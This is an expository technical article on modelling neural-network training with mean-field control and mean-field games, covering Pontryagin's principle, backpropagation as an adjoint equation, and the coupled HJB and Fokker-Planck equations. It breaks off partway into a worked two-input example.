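# Mean-field control and mean-field games as models of neural-network training

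## Residual networks, optimal control and large populations

Mean-field control and mean-field games are related branches of applied mathematics that study very large populations, such as the drivers in a city or the traders in a market. Both track the distribution of the whole population rather than each individual. In mean-field control, a planner chooses one policy for everybody to minimise the total cost. In a mean-field game, each member chooses for itself, taking everyone else's behaviour as given. Since about 2017, some mathematicians have used this theory to describe neural-network training as steering a large population, such as the examples that pass through the network (often millions) or the neurons inside it.

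### A network as a controlled system

A neural network computes an answer by passing an input through a sequence of layers. The input, say an image, enters as a list of numbers x_0. In a residual network each layer keeps the list it receives and adds a correction to it:

x_{l+1} = x_l + f(x_l, θ_l),  for l = 0, 1, …, L − 1.

Here f is a function of fixed form, typically a matrix multiplication followed by a simple nonlinear function applied to each number. The weights, or adjustable numbers, of layer l are written θ_l. The last list, x_L, is the network's output.

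Training requires N examples, each with an input x_0^i and a correct answer y^i, and a loss function Φ that measures how far the network's answer lies from the correct one, for instance by squared distance. The aim is to find weights that make this sum small:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σ_i Φ(x_L^i, y^i) + Σ_l R(θ_l).

The second part, the regulariser, is an optional penalty, for instance on large weights. The usual search method is gradient descent. A computer starts from random weights, calculates the slope of J with respect to every weight, takes a small step downhill and begins again:

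θ^{k+1} = θ^k − η ∇J(θ^k),

where k counts the steps and η sets their size. In practice the computer estimates the slope from a small random batch of examples at each step (stochastic gradient descent). Di Persio and Garbelli (2023), in *From Optimal Control to Mean Field Optimal Transport via Stochastic Neural Networks*, set out the training of residual networks in much this way before they pass to a continuous version.

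Steering a rocket is a typical optimal control problem. The state x(t) is the rocket's position and velocity, and the control θ(t) is the thrust, which the engineer chooses at every moment. The state changes according to the differential equation dx/dt = f(x(t), θ(t)). A running cost, such as fuel use, accumulates during the flight, and a terminal cost depends only on the final state. The engineer looks for the control that minimises their sum.

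Weinan E's *A Proposal on Machine Learning via Dynamical Systems* (2017) applied this picture to deep networks. It starts from the differential equation dz/dt = F(z, W(t)). The simplest numerical method advances in small steps, z_{l+1} = z_l + Δt F(z_l, W_l), and with the step size absorbed into F this is the formula of a residual network. The layer index takes the place of time, the numbers passed from layer to layer are the state, and the weights are the control. The loss is the terminal cost, and the regulariser, if there is one, is the running cost. The differential equation obtained in the limit of infinitely many, infinitely small layers is now called a neural ODE (ordinary differential equation). How closely real networks approximate it is an empirical question. E considered an accurate solution of the equation less important than low training error and stable, efficient training.

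The analogy still has some explanatory value. Experiments by He and colleagues had shown that networks with hundreds or thousands of layers train most easily when each layer passes on its input unchanged, apart from the added correction. E found this "quite expected" from a dynamical systems viewpoint. The output's sensitivity to an early layer is a product with one factor for each later layer, and over a thousand layers that product explodes or vanishes unless each factor is close to the identity.

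The same paper recovers backpropagation, the standard method for calculating the gradient of the loss. A small change to the weights at time t changes the state, and the effect carries forward to the end, where it changes the loss. Multiplying these effects together backward from the end takes less computation than following each one forward separately, because one backward sweep covers every t. Control theorists call the backward variable in this sweep the adjoint, and in a network it is, up to sign, what backpropagation computes.

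E's paper credits Almeida, Pineda and LeCun with the dynamical view in the late 1980s, and LeCun with an early link to control. Others were working along similar lines. The review *Ordinary Differential Equations* (2019) lists seven works from 2016 to 2019 that relate residual networks to differential equations.

Unlike the rocket problem, training has many starting points, and a single set of weights, a shared control, has to serve them all. E calls it "a control problem of an unusual type" for this reason. A simple case of an example in the paper shows how restrictive this is. Let the state z be one positive number with dz/dt = A(t)z, where A(t) is the control. The solution is z(T) = x · exp(∫A(t)dt), so every input x is multiplied by the same factor. No choice of A can send 1 to 2 and leave 3 where it is, though a feedback control could, because it may take a different value at every state.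 E mentions that networks can get around the restriction by placing the data in a higher-dimensional space or by giving each layer a sum of many nonlinear terms instead of one.

### Describing a population by a density

With millions of inputs it becomes awkward to write down every trajectory. The alternative is a density m(t, x), the share of the population per unit of volume near the point x at time t. Suppose that a member at x moves with velocity v(t, x) and that random noise of strength σ jostles it as well. The density then obeys the Fokker-Planck equation:

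∂m/∂t + div(m v) − ν Δm = 0,  m(0, x) = m_0(x),  with ν = σ²/2.

The term div(m v) measures how much more mass flows out of a small region than into it. The term ν Δm spreads the population from crowded places to emptier ones. If there is no noise and every member moves to the right at speed 1, the density shifts to the right without changing shape. If the velocity is instead −x, the density contracts towards the origin. Without noise the equation becomes the continuity equation, in which mass moves but is neither created nor destroyed. This version fits an ordinary residual network, whose layers add no noise. The equation is solved forward in time because the population's starting distribution is known.

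The second equation concerns the best way to move. Let u(t, x) be the value function, the lowest cost that a member at x can still achieve between time t and the end. At the final time T only the terminal cost g remains, so u is known there. An instant earlier, the best move is the one that minimises the cost of that instant plus the value of the place to which it leads, and so on back to the start. Suppose that a member chooses its own velocity v and pays a running cost of ½|v|² for speed plus an amount F(x, m) that depends on its position and on the population. The value function then satisfies the Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman (HJB) equation:

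−∂u/∂t − ν Δu + ½|∇u|² = F(x, m(t)),  u(T, x) = g(x, m(T)).

The best velocity is v = −∇u, which points in the direction that reduces the remaining cost fastest. Other costs and dynamics change the middle term of the equation, but it is always solved backward from the final time.

*Deep Learning for Mean Field Optimal Transport* (Baudelet, Frénais et al., 2024) uses a moving crowd as one of its examples. F may increase with the local density, so that people avoid crowded places, or with the distance from where they want to be. Neither equation can be solved on its own, because people choose their velocity from u, which depends on how crowded each place will be later, and that crowding depends on the velocities they choose. A later section derives the coupled system.

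### Players and planners

These equations first came together in game theory. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can lower their own cost by changing only their own action. Computing one is hard when there are many players, and Hu and Laurière (2023), in *Recent Developments in Machine Learning Methods for Stochastic Control and Games*, present mean-field games as a way to make this tractable. The number of players goes to infinity, so no single player affects the rest, and one can study a typical player against the distribution of all players. Jean-Michel Lasry and Pierre-Louis Lions introduced the idea in the mid-2000s, and Huang, Malhamé and Caines arrived at it independently in the same period under the name "Nash certainty equivalence principle".

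In *Mean field games*, Lasry and Lions (2007) took the term "mean field" from statistical physics, where the individual forces of many particles are replaced by their average. They studied problems in economics and finance in which "rational players" have only limited information about the game. The mean-field approximation improves as the number of players grows, but Hu and Laurière warn that it is not good for a moderately large number.

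Mean-field control, the planner's problem, developed alongside the mean-field game. *Control and Nash games with mean field effect*, by Bensoussan, Frehse and Yam, treats the two together. A representative agent stands in for infinitely many agents with common behaviour and must solve a control problem that depends on their average behaviour.

How far apart the game and the planner's problem can lie is clear from an old traffic example by the economist Arthur Pigou. Two roads lead from a suburb to a station. The first always takes one hour. The second is short but narrow, and takes m hours if a share m of the drivers uses it. Since m is never more than 1, a driver can never lose by taking the second road. In equilibrium everyone takes it, and everyone needs one hour. A planner who assigns drivers to roads would instead minimise the average time:

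m · m + (1 − m) · 1 = m² − m + 1.

The average travel time is lowest at m = ½, when half the drivers need an hour and the other half need thirty minutes, giving an average of ¾ of an hour. The planner's solution is not stable if drivers may choose their road, because anyone on the long road could save half an hour by switching.

*Price of Anarchy for Mean Field Games* (2018) extends the usual measure of this loss, the ratio of the worst equilibrium cost to the planner's cost, to mean-field games. The ratio is 4/3 for Pigou's roads.

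Carmona, Dayanıklı and colleagues (2023) explain the general difference between mean-field games and mean-field control in *From Nash Equilibrium to Social Optimum and vice versa*. J(α; μ) denotes the expected cost to a member who follows policy α while the population evolves as μ. In the game, one holds μ fixed, finds the α that minimises J(α; μ), and requires that a population in which everyone follows α evolves as μ. This is a fixed-point problem. In the control problem, everyone adopts a new policy together, so μ changes with α, and one minimises the resulting cost. The equilibrium of the game never costs less than the solution of the control problem.

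Another driver on Pigou's narrow road adds 2m to the total, m for that driver's own journey and m for the delay to all the others, but drivers in the game count only their own journey. *On the (in)efficiency of MFG equilibria* (Cardaliaguet and Rainer, 2018) shows the same difference in the equations. The planner's backward equation has an extra term for the effect that a member at x has on the costs of everyone else. If an equilibrium has the same total cost as the planner's solution, this term must be zero along it. Where the term is not zero, its size gives bounds on the difference in cost. The term also changes the meaning of u, which in the game is the value function of a single player. Baudelet and colleagues point out that in mean-field control u is generally not a value function and acts as an adjoint instead.

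Suppose that drivers on the narrow road pay a toll worth m hours. They are as selfish as before, but the road now costs them 2m, so they settle at m = ½. The planner's solution has become the equilibrium of a game with different costs. The same holds much more widely. *Optimal Control and Potential Games in the Mean Field* (2024) shows that the minimisers of a general mean-field control problem are Nash equilibria of an associated game, a connection it traces back to Lasry and Lions.

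Games that arise in this way are potential games, which Graber (2024), in *Remarks on potential mean field games*, describes as mean-field games that are also mean-field type control problems. Each player's cost is the derivative of a single function of the whole population, called the potential. This derivative is the rate at which the potential changes when a little more of the population moves to that player's position. Pigou's original game, without the toll, has the potential m²/2 + (1 − m), where m is the traffic on the narrow road and 1 − m is the traffic on the long road. The derivatives with respect to these two amounts are m and 1, which are the driving times on the two roads. The potential is lowest at m = 1, the equilibrium.

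The equilibrium solves a control problem, but the quantity it minimises is the potential, which is usually not the population's average cost. Cardaliaguet and Rainer consider games without a terminal cost in which F enters separately from the cost of moving. They show that if F derives from a potential, the equilibria match the planner's solution from every starting distribution only if F is constant. Particular models can still have efficient equilibria, such as a potential game of electric-vehicle charging that Carmona and colleagues mention. A minimiser of the potential is an equilibrium, but there may be several equilibria, and some of them need not be minimisers. *Synchronization Games* (2024) has a case with two states in which doing nothing is never optimal once the players' wish to be in step is strong enough. The minimiser is then one of the equilibria that lead to a self-organised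 state.

Training a neural network appears to be a control problem, because one procedure sets all the weights to lower one average loss. No part of the network acts like a driver choosing a route to shorten their own trip. Training can still be written as a game, but the modeller then has to specify who the players are and what each one minimizes. In ordinary supervised training, the planner's extra term does not arise, because the loss on one image does not depend on the states of the other images. The images are linked through the weights they share.

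### Two clocks and several populations

In this literature, t can mean either depth or training time. The weights θ_l^k have a layer index l and a training step index k, and either index can be made continuous. The layer index becomes depth time, which runs from input to output, and the step index becomes training time. *Deep Learning Theory Review* (2019), which surveys both kinds of work, uses t for layers in one place and for training iterations in another. The distinction matters because the backward equation of control theory runs backward through the layers, while gradient descent moves only forward in training time, although each of its steps includes a backward pass through the layers.

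What counts as the population also varies. Di Persio and Garbelli treat the training examples as the population. They replace the layer index with continuous time and the finite set of examples with a distribution, so the average loss becomes an expected loss. In a remark, they contrast this with work that treats the neurons as the population, where gradient descent on a very wide network with one hidden layer becomes a flow in the space of distributions. They also mention research that connects mean-field games with generative models, which produce new images or other data. In language models, the tokens (words or fragments of words) could also be treated as the population, since the model represents each token as a moving point.

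| Population | One member | Clock | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training examples | The state of one input inside the network | Depth time | The weights of successive layers |
| Neurons | The weights of one neuron | Training time | Gradient descent |
| Tokens | The list of numbers that represents one token | Depth time | Layers in which the tokens act on one another |
| Generated samples | One sample on its way from random noise to a finished image | The time of the generating process, which resembles depth time | A velocity that a network computes |

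The weights have different roles in the first two rows. They are the control when the population consists of examples and the state when it consists of neurons, so a theorem about one "mean-field limit" may not apply to the other. An older use of the term fits neither row: *Deep Learning Theory Review* applies mean-field theory to how information travels through the layers of wide networks with random weights, where there is no planner and no game. Some of the models in later sections combine the first two rows. In these models, examples flow through a distribution of neurons at every depth, and that distribution changes during training, so depth and training time appear in the same equations.

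## Training as steering the data through the layers

If the training examples are treated as the population, the aim of training is to find one set of weights per layer that moves every input towards its own target. Weinan E sketched this idea in 2017. E, Han and Li (2018) turned it into a precise control problem in *A Mean-Field Optimal Control Formulation of Deep Learning* and proved several theorems about it.

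### One weight curve for a whole distribution

An input x_0 and its target y_0 are a random pair from a distribution μ_0. This distribution stands for all the data that the network might ever meet, and the training set is only a sample from it. The input moves through depth time according to

dx_t/dt = f(x_t, θ_t),  0 ≤ t ≤ T,

while the target stays where it is. After the draw of the pair nothing else is random. The task is to choose the curve of weights θ_t that minimises

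J(θ) = 𝔼[ Φ(x_T, y_0) + ∫_0^T L(x_t, θ_t) dt ].

Here 𝔼 is the average over μ_0, Φ is the loss, and L(x, θ) is the running cost, a regulariser that is often a multiple of |θ|². L without arguments is still the number of layers. The curve θ_t must be bounded but may jump from one depth to the next, so it contains infinitely many parameters.

Statisticians call J the population risk. It cannot be computed because μ_0 is unknown. A real training run instead minimises the empirical risk, which is the average cost over N training pairs. In the model, this is the same control problem with N equally weighted point masses in place of μ_0.

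As E and colleagues themselves point out, "mean-field" has a weaker sense here than in most of the control literature. In a McKean-Vlasov system the velocity of each member depends on the current distribution m_t of the whole population:

dx_t/dt = f(x_t, θ_t, m_t),  where m_t is the distribution of x_t,

usually with random noise as well. Take dx/dt = x̄_t − x, where x̄_t is the population's average position. Every member drifts towards the average, and a few newcomers far to the right pull everyone else to the right. The velocity in E and colleagues' model does not contain m_t. As long as the weights stay fixed, a photograph of a cat follows the same path through the network whatever other photographs are in the data set. The inputs affect one another only through the weights, because the best weights depend on the whole distribution.

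This makes the mathematics much easier. For an interacting population, mathematicians have to prove that the members become nearly independent as their number grows. Here the paths of independently sampled inputs are independent for any sample size N, as long as the weights do not depend on the sample.

In some real networks the inputs do interact. Batch normalisation, a common layer type, subtracts the average of the current batch of inputs from each state, divides by the standard deviation and rescales the result with trainable numbers. E and colleagues write this as a velocity that depends on m_t and expect their theory to carry over under suitable conditions. The planner's extra term from the previous section then returns, because moving one input shifts the batch average, which changes the paths of all the others. Transformers have a different interaction, between the tokens of a single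 input, which a later section covers.

### Pontryagin's principle, averaged over the data

Suppose that θ* is an optimal weight curve and, to begin with, that there is no regulariser. Between the depths τ − ε and τ, replace θ* by some other allowed value ω, which may be far from θ*_τ. Control theorists call this a needle variation: the change may be large, but it lasts only for an instant. Each input leaves the interval displaced from its old path by about ε v_τ, where

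v_τ = f(x*_τ, ω) − f(x*_τ, θ*_τ).

Beyond τ the old weights apply again, and the displacement grows or shrinks with the slope of the velocity field:

dv_t/dt = ∇_x f(x*_t, θ*_t) v_t.

At the end, the expected loss has changed by about ε 𝔼[∇_xΦ(x*_T, y_0) · v_T]. This number cannot be negative, because θ* was optimal.

As before, one backward sweep can replace a separate forward calculation for every τ and ω. Let the adjoint p_t solve an equation that starts from the output:

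dp_t/dt = −∇_x f(x*_t, θ*_t)ᵀ p_t,  p_T = −∇_xΦ(x*_T, y_0).

The product p_t · v_t then stays constant in t, since the two terms in its derivative cancel. Its average at the end is zero or negative, so the same is true at τ:

𝔼[p_τ · f(x*_τ, ω)] ≤ 𝔼[p_τ · f(x*_τ, θ*_τ)].

E and colleagues bring the regulariser back by adding one more coordinate to the state, which accumulates the running cost on the way and joins the loss at the end. With the Hamiltonian

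H(x, p, θ) = p · f(x, θ) − L(x, θ),

the full set of conditions is

dx*_t/dt = f(x*_t, θ*_t),  x*_0 = x_0,

dp*_t/dt = −∇_x H(x*_t, p*_t, θ*_t),  p*_T = −∇_xΦ(x*_T, y_0),

𝔼 H(x*_t, p*_t, θ*_t) ≥ 𝔼 H(x*_t, p*_t, θ) for every allowed θ and almost every t.

The two differential equations hold for each input separately. The population matters only in the inequality, where the same θ has to be best on average over all inputs.

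A very small network shows the effect of averaging over the inputs. Let its state be a single number, and let each layer shift that number by the same amount for every input, so that f = θ. Take the loss ½(x_T − y)² and the running cost ½λθ². Since f does not depend on x, each input's adjoint is constant across the layers and equals y − x_T, the signed distance from the final state to the target. The averaged Hamiltonian 𝔼[p]θ − ½λθ² is largest at θ = 𝔼[p]/λ. If the targets lie on average a distance m to the right of the inputs, this gives θ = m/(λ + T) at every depth. Now suppose that half of the inputs should move right by 1 and the other half left by 1. At θ = 0 the adjoints are +1 and −1 and their average is zero, so the optimal choice is to leave all the inputs where they are.

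The inequality is stronger than the usual condition that a derivative be zero. *Maximum Principle Based Algorithms for Deep Learning* (2017) stresses that an optimal control maximises the Hamiltonian globally, which matters when H is not concave in the weights and may have several peaks. The condition involves no derivative with respect to θ, so it still makes sense if each weight can only be −1 or +1. *PDE Models for Deep Neural Networks* (2024) describes the principle as particularly interesting when the parameters must stay inside a region with a boundary. That paper calls it the minimum principle, which is the same statement with the sign reversed. Under slightly stronger conditions, the averaged Hamiltonian of an optimal network is also the same at every depth.

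However, the principle is only a necessary condition, so weight curves that are not optimal may also satisfy it. E and colleagues also derive an HJB equation that characterises the optimum completely, but its state is the entire distribution of input-target pairs. The next section discusses equations of this kind.

### Backpropagation as the adjoint equation

With the step size Δt written out, a residual layer is x_{l+1} = x_l + Δt f(x_l, θ_l). For one training pair, let g_l be the derivative of its total cost with respect to the state x_l. At the last layer g equals ∇_xΦ, and the chain rule gives the earlier ones:

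g_l = g_{l+1} + Δt [ ∇_x f(x_l, θ_l)ᵀ g_{l+1} + ∇_x L(x_l, θ_l) ].

This recursion is backpropagation. Now put p_l = −g_l:

p_l = p_{l+1} + Δt ∇_x H(x_l, p_{l+1}, θ_l).

This is one backward step of size Δt for the adjoint equation, starting from the correct terminal value. The agreement is exact for any differentiable residual network with a finite number of layers and does not depend on the continuous limit.

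The weights follow in the same way. The derivative of the averaged cost with respect to θ_l is −Δt 𝔼 ∇_θ H(x_l, p_{l+1}, θ_l), with the average now over the training set, so a gradient descent step with step size η is

θ_l ← θ_l + η Δt 𝔼 ∇_θ H(x_l, p_{l+1}, θ_l).

A small gradient-descent step on the loss is thus a small gradient-ascent step on the averaged Hamiltonian, with the states x and adjoints p held at their values from the old weights. A forward pass computes x, a backward pass computes p, and the update uses both.

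Gradient descent stops where 𝔼 ∇_θ H = 0 at every layer. Pontryagin's principle requires the averaged Hamiltonian to have a maximum there, but it may instead have a minimum or a saddle. E and colleagues give an example in which every such point is a maximum. If f(x, θ) = θσ(x), where θ is a matrix and σ is a smooth bounded function such as tanh, and the regulariser is proportional to |θ|², then the averaged Hamiltonian is a quadratic function of θ with a single peak. Every stopping point then satisfies Pontryagin's principle, but it may still be a poor solution because the loss J can be highly non-convex. The link with backpropagation therefore shows how to compute the gradient, but not whether gradient descent reaches an optimal control. A later section covers algorithms that maximise the Hamiltonian directly.

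### What the theorems assume

E and colleagues prove the principle for a velocity f that is bounded and continuous in the weights. They also assume that f, L and Φ have continuous derivatives with respect to the state, and that the data lie in a bounded region. Their uniqueness and sampling theorems further require f, L and Φ to be twice continuously differentiable in both the state and the weights, with bounded, Lipschitz derivatives. (A Lipschitz function changes by at most a fixed multiple, its Lipschitz constant, of the change in its argument.) They describe these assumptions as convenient and did not look for the weakest ones.

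ReLU, one of the most common activation functions, returns positive numbers unchanged and returns zero otherwise. It violates the assumptions in two ways. First, it grows without limit, so f is not bounded. This can be fixed, because bounded weights and inputs keep every state within a bounded region up to depth T, and changing f outside that region does not affect the result. Second, ReLU has a kink at zero, which is harder to fix because the adjoint equation contains ∇_x f, which does not exist there. Software assigns a slope at the kink and backpropagation runs without trouble, but the theorem as stated does not apply.

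Ordinary training also places no upper limit on the weights. For f = tanh(Wx + b), the velocity is bounded for all weights, and the principle itself holds. But the velocity's slope with respect to x grows with W, so no single Lipschitz constant works for all weights, and the slope of the penalty λ|θ|² grows with θ. Even the example θσ(x) with its quadratic penalty meets the stronger conditions only if the weights stay below some limit. One can impose a very high limit, but the constants in the theorems grow with it, and some contain the exponential of a Lipschitz constant times T.

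The uniqueness theorem also requires that T be small and that the Hamiltonian be strongly concave in θ, meaning that it curves downward at a rate of at least some λ_0 > 0. Suppose two weight curves satisfy Pontryagin's principle, and let δ be the largest difference between them at any depth. Strong concavity implies that λ_0 δ² is at most a constant times δ times the resulting difference in states and adjoints. That difference is at most C(T)δ, where C(T) shrinks to zero with T. When T is small enough, both bounds can hold only if δ = 0. The principle then has at most one solution, and any optimal control must be that solution.

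A short horizon severely limits how far the network can move its inputs. If the speed never exceeds 1 and T = 0.1, an input that starts at distance 2 from its target ends at least 1.9 away. E and colleagues loosely interpret small T as low capacity, where the solution is unique but the loss may be high. The networks that people want to train have to move their inputs much further.

### From the population to a finite sample

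A network is trained on N samples, but the goal is good performance on the full distribution μ_0. E and colleagues compare the sampled and population problems through their stationarity conditions. Let F(θ) be 𝔼 ∇_θ H(x_t, p_t, θ_t) as a function of depth t, where x and p are the states and adjoints that θ produces, and let F_N(θ) be the same expression with the expectation replaced by an average over N independent samples. If the weights have no binding constraint, solutions of the population principle satisfy F = 0 and solutions of the sampled principle satisfy F_N = 0.

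Their theorem concerns stable solutions. A solution θ* of F = 0 is stable if, for any two weight curves θ and φ within some distance of it,

‖θ − φ‖ ≤ K ‖F(θ) − F(φ)‖.

Two different curves near θ* must then produce clearly different values of F, so θ* is the only solution in its neighbourhood. The theorem provides a random weight curve θ^N near θ* such that, for every s up to some limit s_0,

P( ‖θ* − θ^N‖ ≥ C s ) ≤ 4 exp( −N s² / (K_1 + K_2 s) ).

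This curve solves F_N = 0 with a probability that also approaches 1 exponentially fast in N. For small s the exponent is roughly −Ns²/K_1, so the typical distance shrinks like 1/√N. In the proof, F_N is close to F with high probability because it is an average of N independent bounded terms. Stability then allows a version of Newton's method, started near θ*, to converge to an exact zero of F_N. If the averaged Hamiltonian also curves downward along θ*, then with high probability θ^N is a strict local maximum of the sampled Hamiltonian at each depth.

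As a corollary, the population costs J(θ^N) and J(θ*) differ by s or more only with a similarly small probability. The weights from the finite sample therefore do almost as well on new data as θ* does. E and colleagues point out that this holds for infinitely many parameters, whereas classical bounds based on a model's complexity get worse as parameters are added.

The theorem only partly explains generalisation in real networks, that is, their performance on new data. It shows that the sampled problem has a solution near each stable population solution. The sampled problem may also have solutions with no counterpart in the population problem, such as weights that memorise the training set, and gradient descent may end at one of those. The population solution θ* may also be a poor one, since F = 0 is only a stationarity condition.

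The stability requirement also leaves out an important regime, in which a network without a regulariser fits every training example exactly. Under a squared loss, the terminal values −∇_xΦ are then all zero, so every adjoint is zero at every depth and the sampled Hamiltonian is zero for every choice of weights. Any weight curve that fits the data exactly therefore satisfies the sampled principle, whether or not it does well on new inputs. With infinitely many weights and finitely many examples, such curves generally form continuous families, and a stable solution cannot belong to one. E and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty for flat directions in general, where one can hope to find a sampled solution near the flat set but not near a particular point of it.

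### The same problem in terms of densities

Bonnet, Cipriani and colleagues (2021), in *A Measure Theoretical Approach to the Mean-field Maximum Principle for Training NeurODEs*, replace the random trajectories with the distribution μ_t of the pairs (x_t, y). The pairs move without noise, so μ_t obeys the continuity equation, and the problem is to minimise

∫ Φ(x, y) dμ_T(x, y) + λ ∫_0^T |θ_t|² dt  subject to  ∂_t μ_t + div_x( f(x, θ_t) μ_t ) = 0.

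A training set is the special case in which μ_0 consists of N point masses. The conditions for an optimum are the continuity equation together with

∂_t ψ + ∇_x ψ · f(x, θ_t) = 0,  ψ(T, x, y) = Φ(x, y),

θ_t = −(1/2λ) ∫ ∇_θ f(x, θ_t)ᵀ ∇_x ψ dμ_t.

The function ψ(t, x, y) is the final loss of an input that is at x at time t, has target y, and follows the current weights from there. It is not a value function, because it involves no minimisation. Its gradient is the adjoint with the sign reversed, so ∇_xψ = −p along each trajectory. The formula for θ_t is the condition 𝔼 ∇_θ H = 0 for a quadratic regulariser, so the two papers describe the same optimum in different variables.

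The density version leads to a stronger uniqueness result, which requires a large λ instead of a short horizon. Given any weight curve in a suitable bounded set, one can solve the forward equation for μ and the backward equation for ψ, then insert both into the right-hand side of the formula for θ_t to get a new weight curve. Bonnet and colleagues prove that for large enough λ this procedure brings any two curves closer together, so repeating it leads to a single fixed point. For such λ, the cost J is strictly convex on a large enough ball of weight curves, because the curvature of the penalty outweighs any negative curvature of the loss. Pontryagin's principle is then sufficient as well as necessary for optimality. The optimal weights also vary continuously with depth, with a Lipschitz bound, a property one can look for in trained networks.

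A large penalty on the weights has the same drawback as a short horizon. In the small network above, the inputs move a distance mT/(λ + T), which tends to zero as λ grows. Bonnet and colleagues saw this in a one-dimensional experiment, where the points stopped short of their labels with λ = 0.1. With λ = 0.0001, the points arrived early and the computed weights oscillated from one iteration to the next.

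The two papers cover different layers. Bonnet and colleagues allow the Lipschitz constant of f to grow with the weights, so they need no limit on W in tanh(Wx + b), but they require a bound on the size of f that does not depend on the weights. The table applies the published assumptions to three simple layers with a quadratic penalty.

| Layer | Pontryagin's principle, E and colleagues | Uniqueness and sampling, E and colleagues | Uniqueness for large λ, Bonnet and colleagues |
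|---|---|---|---|
| tanh(Wx + b) | Covered | Only with a limit on the weights | Covered |
| W tanh(x) | Only with a limit on the weights | Only with a limit on the weights | Not covered |
| ReLU(Wx + b) | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |

Bonnet and colleagues also bound the effect of a finite sample. For large λ, the population loss under the population's optimal weights and the training loss under the sample's optimal weights differ by at most C · W_1(μ_0^N, μ_0), where W_1 is the Wasserstein distance between the training set and the distribution from which it came. Unlike E and colleagues' estimate, this bound compares the unique optima of the two problems, but its rate is slower. The Wasserstein distance is the largest difference in average over all functions with Lipschitz constant at most 1, and in d dimensions it can shrink as slowly as N^(−1/d). In 20 dimensions, halving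 it could take about a million times as many examples. Bonnet and colleagues expect real data to lie near surfaces of much lower dimension, which would improve the rate.

They present the bound as a rigorous explanation of double descent, which usually means that the error on new data falls as a network grows, rises near the size at which the network can just fit its training set, and then falls again. The bound depends on the number of examples but not on the number of parameters, which is infinite in this model. It can explain why a strongly regularised network of this kind need not overfit, but not why the error rises and then falls again as a network grows.

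One of their lemmas is closer to practice because it holds for any weight curve θ, including non-optimal weights found by gradient descent. It shows that the training cost and the population cost differ by at most a constant times W_1(μ_0^N, μ_0). The constant contains the factor exp(K∫_0^T(1 + |θ_t|)dt), where K comes from the Lipschitz condition on f. With K = T = 1 and weights of size 10, this factor is about 60,000.

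## The coupled Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman and Fokker-Planck equations

Pontryagin's principle follows each input along its own path, while the Fokker-Planck and HJB equations use functions defined at every state and depth. The coupled system describes a neural network only if its layers can use different parameters for different states, but ordinary layers use the same parameters for all states.

### Derivation from a Lagrangian

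Ganaba (2022), in *Multisymplectic Formulation of Deep Learning Using Mean–Field Type Control and Nonlinear Stability*, adds random noise to the layers of a residual network to account for uncertainty. With layers of thickness Δt, such a network computes

x_{l+1} = x_l + Δt f(x_l, θ_l) + σ√Δt ξ_l,

where ξ_l is a vector of independent standard normal numbers, drawn afresh for every input and every layer. The factor √Δt keeps the total amount of noise the same however many layers there are. As the layers become infinitely thin, the density m(t, x) of the inputs obeys the Fokker-Planck equation with velocity f(x, θ) and ν = σ²/2. Suppose for now that the control θ(t, x) may differ at every state. The aim is to minimise

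J = ∫ g(x) m(T, x) dx + ∫_0^T ∫ L(x, θ(t, x)) m(t, x) dx dt,

where g is the loss as a function of the final state and L is the running cost.

The density cannot be chosen freely, because it has to obey the Fokker-Planck equation. The standard way to handle such a constraint is to multiply it by a price, called a Lagrange multiplier, and add it to the cost. This constraint applies at every state and depth, so the multiplier is a function u(t, x):

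𝓛(m, θ, u) = J − ∫_0^T ∫ u [ ∂m/∂t + div(m f) − ν Δm ] dx dt.

Integration by parts moves the derivatives from m to u, provided that m vanishes far away:

𝓛 = ∫ u(0, x) m_0(x) dx + ∫ [ g(x) − u(T, x) ] m(T, x) dx + ∫_0^T ∫ [ ∂u/∂t + ν Δu + f·∇u + L ] m dx dt.

At an optimum, small changes in u, m or θ must leave 𝓛 unchanged to first order. For u this gives back the Fokker-Planck equation. For the final density m(T, x) it requires u(T, x) = g(x), and for the density at earlier depths it requires the last square bracket to be zero. The control appears only in f·∇u + L, separately at each state and depth, so the best θ(t, x) minimises that sum there. Together these conditions form the coupled system:

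∂m/∂t + div( m f(x, θ*) ) − ν Δm = 0,  m(0, x) = m_0(x),

−∂u/∂t − ν Δu − min_θ [ f(x, θ)·∇u + L(x, θ) ] = 0,  u(T, x) = g(x),

θ*(t, x) = the θ that attains this minimum.

If the control is the velocity itself, f = θ, and the running cost is ½|θ|², then θ* = −∇u and the second equation is the HJB equation from the opening section without the crowd cost F.

The rewritten 𝓛 also gives a short proof that θ* is optimal when u is smooth. Any control and the density it produces satisfy the constraint, so 𝓛 equals J. If u solves the HJB equation, the term with g − u(T, x) vanishes, and the last bracket is nonnegative because its minimum over θ is zero. Hence J ≥ ∫ u(0, x) m_0(x) dx for every control, and θ* attains this bound.

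In supervised learning the loss on one image does not depend on the other images, so m does not appear in the equation for u. One can solve the HJB equation first and then use its solution to move the density. The two equations depend on each other only when f, L or the final cost depends on m, as in networks with batch normalisation or when the goal is to make the final density match a given one. In the matching problem, g becomes the derivative of the final cost with respect to the density, which is unknown until the density reaches the last layer.

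The density can cover pairs (x, y), with y constant in time. The control cannot depend on y, because the network would then need the right answer to decide where to move its input. If the control may depend on x, the best θ(t, x) minimises the average of f·∇u + L over all the pairs that are at x at time t.

### One set of weights for every state

With the shared control of an ordinary residual network, 𝓛 keeps its form, but the minimisation over θ now has to come after the integral over x. The conditions for u and θ become

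−∂u/∂t − ν Δu − f(x, θ_t)·∇u − L(x, θ_t) = 0,  u(T, x) = g(x),

θ_t minimises ∫ [ f(x, θ)·∇u(t, x) + L(x, θ) ] m(t, x) dx.

The equation for u no longer contains a minimum and is linear in u. Without noise, it is a transport equation like the one for Bonnet and colleagues' function ψ. Its solution is the expected remaining cost under the current weights. The condition on θ_t holds only on average over the data, as in Pontryagin's principle.

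In standard mean-field control, each agent's control depends on its own state. Daudin and Delarue (2026), in *Genericity of Polyak-Lojasiewicz Inequalities for Entropic Mean-Field Neural ODEs*, call their model of a residual network a non-standard mean-field control problem because all agents apply the same control at time t, wherever they are. They consider this the right assumption for machine learning. In both cases, one velocity field moves the whole population. A feedback control can set the field's value separately at each point, whereas in a network the field must be one of the functions f(·, θ) that its type of layer can represent.

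In Daudin and Delarue's model, the control at each depth is a probability distribution over weights (covered in the next section), but the equations have the same structure. They point out that the forward equation has a condition at the input and the backward equation has one at the output, which makes uniqueness hard to guarantee. They do not expect a unique solution from every starting distribution.

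### A worked example with two inputs

Let the state be a single number. The inputs are +1 and −1 with equal probability, the target is 0 for both, and T = 1. The loss is x²/2, the running cost is half the squared velocity, and there is no noise.

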